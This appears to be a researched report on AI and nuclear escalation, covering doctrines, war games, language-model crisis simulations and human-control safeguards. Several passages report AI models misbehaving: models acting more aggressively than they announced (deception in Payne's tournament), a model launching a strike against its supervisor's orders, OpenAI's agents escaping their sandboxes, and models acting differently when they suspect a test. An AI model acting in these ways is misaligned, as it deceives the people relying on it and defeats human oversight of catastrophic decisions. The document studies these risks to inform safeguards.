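### Nuclear replies to non-nuclear attacks

Some governments deliberately keep open the option of answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

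| Country and document | What might lead to a nuclear reply |
|---|---|
| United States, Nuclear Posture Review, 2018 | "Significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including on civilian infrastructure and on nuclear command or warning systems |
| United States, Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "Extreme circumstances" in which the vital interests of the country or its allies are at stake |
| Russia, nuclear doctrine, 2024 | Conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, or action against important state or military sites that would disrupt nuclear retaliation |
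| North Korea, nuclear forces law, 2022 | A "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" |
| Britain, Integrated Review, 2021 | Britain may reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them if "emerging technologies" pose a threat comparable to weapons of mass destruction |
| China, long-standing policy | Nothing short of a nuclear attack, because China promises never to use nuclear weapons first |

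North Korea's law is the most alarming of these. Schneider points out that it allows a pre-emptive nuclear strike if leaders judge such an attack to be "on the horizon". The law also provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers command of the nuclear forces. North Korea's leaders could mistake a spy's intrusion for an attack that meets this second condition.

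An attack on banks and payments could fit the wording of the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, because the US government classes financial services as critical infrastructure. But the review reserved nuclear weapons for extreme circumstances, and a few days without card payments would almost certainly not qualify. The attack would fit Russia's wording only if it also disrupted Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, for example by disabling power supplies or telephone networks that banks share with the armed forces.

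Public opinion probably wouldn't push leaders towards a nuclear reply either. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* reports a survey by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave in which Americans thought a cyberattack that caused billions of dollars in economic damage deserved about the same retaliation as one that killed several people. They wanted the harshest responses when many people had died, so a financial attack might provoke far more anger if it also shut down hospitals.

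Vague threats are meant to make enemies cautious, and some evidence suggests that threats can deter hackers. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) describe a game their team ran 394 times with 1,090 players. Each player chose an action, received threats from the others and could then change course. Players who had planned a cyberattack were as likely to back down as players who had planned a conventional attack.

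The players understood the threats and had something to lose, which may not be true of an AI acting on its own. For instance, a nuclear doctrine aimed at governments would have given OpenAI's agents no reason to stop.

### When strikes come faster than decisions

AI can help armed forces find targets in images and other intelligence, which lets them strike more places in a day. Suppose an air force strikes 40 targets a day, and one target in 1,000 is part of the enemy's nuclear command, though the attacker doesn't know it. The chance of hitting at least one such target in a day is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. If AI raises the number of strikes to 400 a day, the chance rises to about 33%, even if the AI makes no more mistakes per target than people do. Leaders who reviewed the campaign once a day would have to review it every 2.4 hours to keep the same number of strikes between reviews.

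The Pentagon's use of AI in its 2026 war with Iran is poor evidence about whether faster targeting would lead a nuclear-armed enemy to escalate, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Two attacks in 2025 are more informative.

In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike targeted the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) reports that the missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

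The adviser may have had an interest in stressing the danger. The time was short mainly because the two countries are neighbours and the missile flies at almost three times the speed of sound, not because of AI. Su and colleagues also see a risk that Pakistan will now want AI to speed up its nuclear-related responses.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks parked nearby. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drones hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The attack came closer than most to meeting the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine, although losing some bombers would not have stopped Russia from retaliating with its missiles and submarines.

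Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on the day of the Nur Khan strike. So a nuclear-armed state can absorb an attack on or near its nuclear forces without using them. But Pakistan and Russia both had time to see that the attacks were limited. They might have reacted differently if hundreds more strikes had followed within hours.

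Faster warfare could also lead leaders to consider fewer options. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may choose from responses generated by an algorithm and neglect more creative ones. Those might include stopping to call the other side.

### Fear of losing hidden weapons

Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide a second-strike capability only if an enemy can't find them all. AI could help an enemy search by combining satellite images, radio signals and commercial data. Shaw and colleagues note that a smartphone can exchange up to 200 pieces of data with a phone mast, and that data brokers may sell some of this information. An enemy might therefore be able to find missile launchers by tracking their crews.

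To disarm a country in a surprise attack, an enemy would need to find all of its nuclear weapons. Suppose the country has five submarines at sea, and any one of them could destroy many cities. If the enemy has an independent 50% chance of finding each submarine, it has about a 3% chance of finding all five. Even at 90% each, the chance of finding all five is only about 59%, so attacking would be reckless. However, the chances would not be independent if one new detection method worked against every submarine.

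A government might act on its fears long before an enemy's technology became that good. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI could pressure countries to "use or lose" their weapons. A country with a small arsenal, such as North Korea, would probably be the most tempted. It might fire a few weapons early to frighten its enemy into stopping, even if it had no hope of winning a nuclear war.

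Several countries are already debating these fears. Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly worried the United States would learn to track their mobile launchers. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, argued that the United States should have mobile land-based missiles in case its submarines become easier to find. More mobile missiles would make a second strike more secure, but a country could also respond by preparing to launch on warning, which would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

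AI could also help the side that is hiding its weapons, for example by creating convincing decoys and false radio signals. Acton argued in 2018 that the United States could not deprive Russia or China of their ability to retaliate, then or in the foreseeable future. That was before today's AI, but destroying hundreds of moving weapons at once still takes more than good software for finding them.

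### How people react in surveys and games

According to the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, most specialists in nuclear strategy think cyberattacks make nuclear war more likely, but researchers who have studied past cyberattacks find little sign that they lead to violence. She and Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, surveyed almost 1,100 Americans and described the results in Good Authority before publishing their research in a journal in 2019. Each person read about an imaginary attack on American infrastructure. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42% supported air strikes in response if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear.

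This suggests that people see cyberattacks as less provocative even when they kill just as many people. This may be because no cyberattack had ever caused such harm, so respondents had trouble imagining one. Still, 42% is a lot of support for bombing a country that investigators might later find was not responsible.

Leaders might also behave differently from the public. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 people, many with government or military experience, play the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country. The 115 teams first faced an uprising that a nuclear-armed neighbour had stirred up in a border region. Ninety-seven of them then played a more serious scenario, in which the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

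The researchers told some teams that their side had a cyber weapon likely to stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. They told other teams that the enemy had such a weapon, that both sides had one, or that neither did.

| Who had the cyber weapon | Nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Nuclear use in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
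| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the enemy | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

Fear of losing control does not seem to have led to early nuclear use. None of the teams that only the enemy could hack launched a nuclear strike, and many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. Confidence seems to have been more dangerous. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had the cyber weapon when the enemy did not used it, often alongside plans to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. More than 30% of the teams without the weapon still planned a cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear command.

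Only nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The teams also had no live opponent, and the researchers had made the cyber weapon far more powerful than a real one would probably be. But the players' overconfidence is worrying, because AI is getting better at finding and exploiting flaws. A general who hears that an AI has found a way to disable the enemy's missiles may believe it too readily, and nobody can fully test such a weapon before using it.

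Some teams that feared being hacked created another danger by giving junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planning to automate the decision, so that they could still retaliate. One team authorised its commanders to launch after a successful attack on its command system, even if no nuclear weapon had been used. Under that order, a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war.

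## What do AI models choose in simulated nuclear crises?

Researchers have also run war games with AI models in place of human players. The models turned to nuclear weapons almost every time in some tests and almost never in others. Much of the difference comes from how researchers designed the tests.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which a single language model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter explain in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that all five models tested tended to escalate unpredictably and occasionally used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war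 game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models. In some cases, a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

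### A tournament between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. Each then announced an intended action and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a score, but the models saw only its description. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the higher-scoring option, and a lead of five points won the game.

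Payne measured deception by comparing what the models announced with what they did. Claude's actions nearly always matched its announcements at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels they went further than announced in 60 to 70% of cases.

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level. Each model has 14 results, because a game against a copy of itself counts twice.

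| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against major cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row is misleading unless readers know that Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything higher on the escalation ladder, the computer had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing that choice with one up to three steps higher. Only the affected side knew that this was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars happened this way, after it chose a final warning in one game and several battlefield nuclear strikes in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale war, and it did so once, in a scenario whose instructions said that the side that struck first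 would probably survive.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only escalate a crisis and that Payne's totals include them. This is a strong objection to the figures for full-scale war. Claude's zero may also be partly luck, since an accident could have turned its threats against cities into attacks. Accidents distort the figures for lower levels of escalation less, but one could still turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons into a nuclear strike.

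Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models could have told their opponents that an escalation was unintended, and Payne invited them in the prompts to consider doing so, but none did. Opponents usually interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression.

### Did the models use nuclear weapons in 95% of games?

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London, where Payne works, applied the same figure to nuclear threats in the headline of its announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Payne's paper gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, and later as the share with tactical nuclear use.

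The second claim counts every game in which at least one side chose limited nuclear use or a higher option. But two of the higher options, the threat against cities and the final warning, don't involve firing anything. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat in a game that had not crossed the nuclear threshold. The models therefore used nuclear weapons in at most 20 of the 21 games, possibly slightly fewer. That is still a very high number, and Payne writes that all three models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as just another step on the ladder.

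### How deadlines changed GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 looked cautious until it was running out of time. It reached limited nuclear use or higher in one of its six results from games without a deadline and in all eight from games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The average escalation level of Claude's and Gemini's actions hardly changed with a deadline.

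In one game, the side holding more territory after 15 turns would get all the disputed mining rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the enemy might launch a massive nuclear strike within hours. In another, defeat would destroy the government and "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the contest over mining rights, where survival was not at stake. This supports Payne's explanation, but the evidence comes from only two games. Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, but the paper's tables list no such games.

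Even so, the result matters for testing, because someone who tried GPT-5.2 only in simulated crises without a deadline could have concluded that it was safe. In a real crisis, a president may have only minutes to decide after receiving a missile warning.

### Why no model made a concession

Eight of the 30 options involved giving ground, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest option any model chose, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, accounted for 45 of about 650 choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

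The rules are a simpler explanation. The side that escalated further gained territory, so a model that conceded while its opponent pressed on would always lose territory. The instructions also discouraged compromise. In one scenario, backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another it would invite challenges around the world. Using a nuclear weapon even had a lasting benefit, because threats against cities gained much more territory after either side had used one. Players who wanted to win had good reason to escalate, whatever their training. A fairer test of whether models can compromise would include crises that a small concession could settle on good terms.

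Nuclear attacks rarely made the other side back down. After a model chose limited nuclear use or a more severe option, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in four of 28 cases (14%), according to Payne's table, though the paper's text gives 18%. Both figures describe how these models responded to one another under the simulation's rules, and a human leader might react very differently to a real nuclear explosion.

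Models don't always escalate when they can choose their own goals. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a simulated border dispute in which models played two nuclear-armed countries and set their own agendas. Both countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons and ran the crisis again, both sides avoided war without any demonstrations. Two runs are very little evidence, but they suggest that Payne's results depend partly on the models having to win a contest.

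### Asking for advice 380,000 times

Jensen and colleagues, of CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models for advice instead of making them compete. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the countries and some of the wording, then asked eight models each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

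In one scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have halved America's nuclear forces. The model has to recommend one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Gemini recommended a nuclear threat, on the grounds that a nuclear attack would be disproportionate but a conventional response might not deter China.

Across all the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. In the table, "mixed answers" means that a model's five answers to a prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.

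| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear attack | All five answers the same | Mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | less than 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
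| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but the models' tendency to pick options in particular positions was too small to explain most of the disagreement. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers to a question. An officer who asks once probably won't see that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who already wants to make a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

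Gemini gave the most consistent answers of any model, but it recommended nuclear attacks most often. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

How often the models recommended nuclear options depended heavily on which country they were advising. They did so in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and just under 10% for the United States. GLM did so in 55% of its answers for North Korea. Some of this may reflect real policies, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. When advising China, the models also often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore don't call the differences bias. But an American analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour might expect nuclear threats partly because of how the model responds to the country's name.

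Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the idea of a large nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They increased the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no clear change.

Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. In almost every answer, the models opposed building nuclear weapons in countries that did not have them.

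### Why the same model looks safe in one test and dangerous in another

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario designed to make nuclear war as attractive as possible. Each model advised a country in the last round of a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that the country's leaders expected to win.

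GPT-5.2 is the only model that took part in all three recent studies, and its results differed enormously.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, without a deadline | Win a long contest | Limited nuclear use or higher in 1 of 6 results |
| Payne, with a deadline | Win before time ran out | Limited nuclear use or higher in 8 of 8 results |
| Jensen and colleagues | Give advice once, with no score | Nuclear attack in less than 0.01% of answers |
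| Touchent, in English | Make one move, with launching sure to win | Nuclear launch in every run |

GPT-5.2 launched every time even when its side was already certain to win, so its restraint in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios did not come from a fixed rule against nuclear use. But the test removed almost every reason not to launch, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would recommend a real nuclear attack.

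Payne's results differ from those of Jensen and colleagues partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. According to the LessWrong critique, the most aggressive model in Payne's tournament chose limited nuclear use or higher in at most 11% of its actions. The games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an 11% chance of making such a choice on each turn, independently of the other turns, it would do so at least once in 1 − 0.89¹⁶, or about 85%, of 16-turn games. Payne recorded a similar figure, 86%, for Claude.

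The same arithmetic makes the results from Jensen and colleagues less reassuring. Gemini recommended a nuclear attack in about 2% of answers. If each answer were independent, a user who asked for advice 16 times during a crisis would have a 28% chance of getting at least one such recommendation. Questions in a real crisis aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

At least 268 of the roughly 650 choices in Payne's games, about 40%, involved some kind of nuclear signal, threat or attack. Jensen and colleagues' models recommended nuclear threats or attacks in no more than 23% of answers. Payne's category is broader, since it includes steps such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. His models were also competing for territory against an opponent that kept escalating, while the other study had no scoring.

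The results also depend on the options offered. Two of the five options in Jensen and colleagues' study were nuclear, so a random choice would have been nuclear 40% of the time. The models chose nuclear options much less often than that. In Payne's games, ten of the 30 options were nuclear, and the models chose them more often than chance. Neither list included asking for more information or consulting an ally. When Jensen and colleagues reran some escalation prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed in the study combined existing options or added conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

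### Can users make a model less aggressive?

Elbaum and Panter argue that simple changes can make language models much less likely to escalate. They tested this in Rivera and colleagues' war game with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to be hard to restrain because its developer had given it little safety training. Actions scored from −2 for peaceful steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear attack. The researchers ran the game ten times with each change.

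| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Moderately less randomness | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think about balancing goals and risks before acting | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about ways to de-escalate before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. There were also no nuclear attacks with the instruction to think about de-escalation, but the ten original games had only about six, so this is weak evidence that the instruction prevents them. Escalation still increased over the 14 days whichever change was made, but by less.

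The setting that controls randomness is called temperature, and lowering it makes a model favour its most likely answer more strongly. Suppose a model has two possible answers and recommends a nuclear threat with probability p at a temperature of 1. In a simplified case where each answer is a single word, the probability at temperature T becomes

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

Halving the temperature reduces p from 20% to about 6%, but raises it from 60% to about 69%. At a temperature close to zero, a model with p at 60% would recommend the threat almost every time. A low temperature therefore prevents rare aggressive answers but makes common ones more frequent. Lowering the temperature worked well for Mistral-7B, whose escalation presumably came mostly from less likely choices, but it could make a model that usually favours force more dangerous.

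Changing the language a model reasons in can also have a large effect. In Touchent's game, when Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. To test whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered more, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate from the original 40%, even though the model was presumably already reasoning in English.

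Touchent suggests that Japanese writing more often connects nuclear weapons with their victims, but can't inspect the models' training data to check. In the English runs of this scenario, Claude launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The method didn't help with the models that launched most readily. Five of the nine, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

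Elbaum and Panter found that a careful user can make one small model less aggressive in one game. This result is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A careless or hostile user can also make the model more aggressive by adding a deadline or demanding a win.

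### From a game to a real adviser

None of these studies can estimate how likely an AI adviser is to cause a nuclear war. The scenarios were clearly games or hypothetical questions, and Touchent had to present the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model might be more aggressive in a game because nobody can get hurt. It might also be more careful if it treats the scenario as a likely test of its behaviour, as many newer models do.

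It is also hard to say whether the models are more dangerous than people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to human players. Human teams used nuclear weapons much less often in Schneider and colleagues' war game than the models did in Payne's, but they faced a different crisis under different rules. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts more directly, but their study used older models and involved no nuclear weapons.

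One well-designed game in which a model recommends nuclear use is enough to disprove the claim that it never will, but the claim can't be proved by any number of peaceful games. The disagreement between repeated answers is probably the finding that applies most directly to a real adviser, because it doesn't depend on a score or an artificial enemy. An officer who received one confident recommendation couldn't tell that the model might have given a different one if asked again.

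A real AI adviser would also have intelligence reports, software tools and instructions that none of the tests included. These could improve its advice or introduce the kind of deadline that changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each complete system as its users will run it. They also warn that a model that readily suggests nuclear threats could help make such threats seem normal.

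The leading companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies with newer ones. The replacements may be safer or more dangerous, since even models from the same company and generation can differ greatly. In Touchent's English game with the two sides evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

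## Which safeguards keep nuclear decisions in human hands?

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But governments have made no formal commitment not to let AI make launch decisions, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). They have mostly made political statements, which differ on how much of the decision a person must control.

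### What governments have promised

The broadest promises cover the information behind a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself. The narrowest cover only the last step.

| Promise | Operative words | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use | No, a later president can change it |
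| Paper by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control of actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | No |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | It is a statement of policy in US law and binds no other country |
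| Presidents Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as a US minister described it | Unclear |

None of these promises gives another country a way to check that its rival is keeping them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* quotes the US law, which is narrower than the 2022 review. Suppose an AI writes the intelligence summary and ranks the options, the President picks one, and two officers turn their keys. That would satisfy the law and probably the Biden–Xi statement, but it would satisfy the 2022 review only if people also controlled how the summary was made.

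The newest promise is the hardest to interpret. Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television the next day (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers all major military operations, including nuclear ones. But a general who approves a campaign on Monday is arguably "involved" in every strike an AI orders that week. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

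Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Pakistan had signed a non-binding blueprint on military AI. The commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which would allow Russia to change its position as the technology improves.

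Some countries without nuclear weapons worry that promising human control over these weapons would make a human decision to use them seem legitimate. In 2023 the United States left a sentence on such control out of a declaration on military AI because officials from these countries had questioned it. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions aren't binding.

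### What the Geneva decision covers

On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries did not commit to binding rules. The talks centred on a convention that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

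Even a strong accord would not address most of the nuclear problem, because the convention deals with conventional weapons and the talks do not cover software that interprets a missile warning or prepares a president's briefing. An accord could still make a conventional war less likely to turn nuclear, for example by requiring a person to approve a drone's attack on a base that houses nuclear bombers. But Russia considers it inappropriate even to discuss the "forms and degrees" of human involvement, and the United States prefers the term human judgment to human control.

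### Why a person's approval may not be enough

Requiring a human to make the decision is a good safeguard against an AI that tries to act alone, but a weak one against an AI that has selected what the human sees. Suppose an AI picks ten of 400 intelligence reports for a briefing, the President has five minutes, and an aide needs one minute to check a report against its source. The aide can check five of the ten reports and none of the 390 that the AI left out, so nobody in the room can tell whether the omitted reports would have changed the President's decision.

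Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, thinks this kind of influence may matter more than giving AI authority over the weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly asks, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, what human control means if leaders have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up. Automation bias makes this worse because a person who is supposed to decide may end up only observing the machine's decisions.

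The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams", according to Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The statement is too vague to tell whether this means only routine analysis far removed from any launch decision.

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between countries must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Some safeguards need such an agreement, but a single government could adopt others immediately.

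### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent and comprehensive check of whether a country's nuclear systems could allow the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States conducted one in 2022. Reviewers look for ways a fault could lead to disaster. In 1979, for example, a simulated attack appeared on screens that showed real warnings. An earlier review might have identified that risk and recommended separating simulations from those screens.

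The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews designed for AI. Older reviews relied on the assumption that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. That may not hold for a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. Reviewers will also be hard to find, since most people who build advanced AI don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officers and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

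The Federation of American Scientists suggests that such a review measure how often the AI confidently presents false information, using data like those it would handle in service. Examiners would also observe officers using it while tired, distracted or under pressure, since people in those conditions may miss errors they would otherwise catch. A separate team would attack the system, for instance by tampering with its training data. The Federation also wants military AI specialists to join the council that oversees American nuclear weapons.

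A review is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt, because a government can conduct one without trusting its rivals or waiting for a treaty. But a model update can make the findings outdated, so each significant update would require a new review. They are also likely to be secret, so a review does little to reassure anyone else.

### Firebreaks and forbidden functions

The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on building automatic firebreaks into command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. It has not published a design, but existing technology suggests some possibilities.

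One safeguard is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. An AI could receive satellite images through it but send nothing back to the satellites. Another could carry the AI's analysis to a screen but not to any computer that arms, moves or launches a weapon. The barrier has to be hardware, or a simple program on a separate machine, because an AI might find a way around restrictions in software it can reach. For example, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes through a server that the company had connected on purpose.

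A firebreak could also apply to conventional targeting. In the earlier example of an air force striking 400 targets a day, one target in 1,000 was secretly part of the enemy's nuclear command, and the chance of hitting at least one in a day was about 33%. If the targeting software blocked strikes on any site on a protected list without a senior officer's permission, and the list included three-quarters of those nuclear targets, the chance of hitting one by mistake would fall to about 10%. The remaining risk comes from sites whose nuclear role the attacker doesn't know about, which no software rule can protect.

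These barriers stop an AI from acting, but it could still mislead people, because a false report can travel down a one-way link as easily as a true one. Governments could therefore also keep AI out of certain functions. The Federation of American Scientists notes that using AI to model how warheads age carries much less operational risk than using it for early warning or to advise leaders. Su and colleagues suggest borrowing from the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier systems.

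A government might let AI predict when equipment needs repair, let it flag a possible missile launch only alongside the original sensor data, and forbid it from raising alert levels or recommending nuclear strikes. These rules are harder to enforce in borderline cases, because an AI-written summary from an ordinary intelligence office can reach the President without the AI doing anything forbidden.

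### Keeping sensors independent

In the earlier peacetime example, an alarm given by both of two independent warning systems was about 99% likely to be real. If one in a hundred of each system's false alarms came from an error they share, both would give a false alarm together about once in a million days instead of once in 100 million. The chance that a joint alarm was real would then fall to about half.

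A small amount of shared software can remove most of the benefit of a second sensor. One remedy is to show officers each sensor's data separately before any program combines them. Another is to use different software for each sensor, but buying AI models from two companies may not be enough. In Ross and colleagues' market test, using different suppliers did not make the models' errors noticeably less alike. Engineers would have to test whether this is also true of warning software, which is a different kind of program. A safer choice might be to use AI with one sensor and older, rule-based software with the other.

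### Promises not to hack nuclear networks

Because nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites and networks, an intrusion meant for one can alarm the people who run the other. Su and colleagues describe a dialogue in which Chinese and American experts identified several such dangers, including spying on nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) and attacks by third parties who want to provoke a war.

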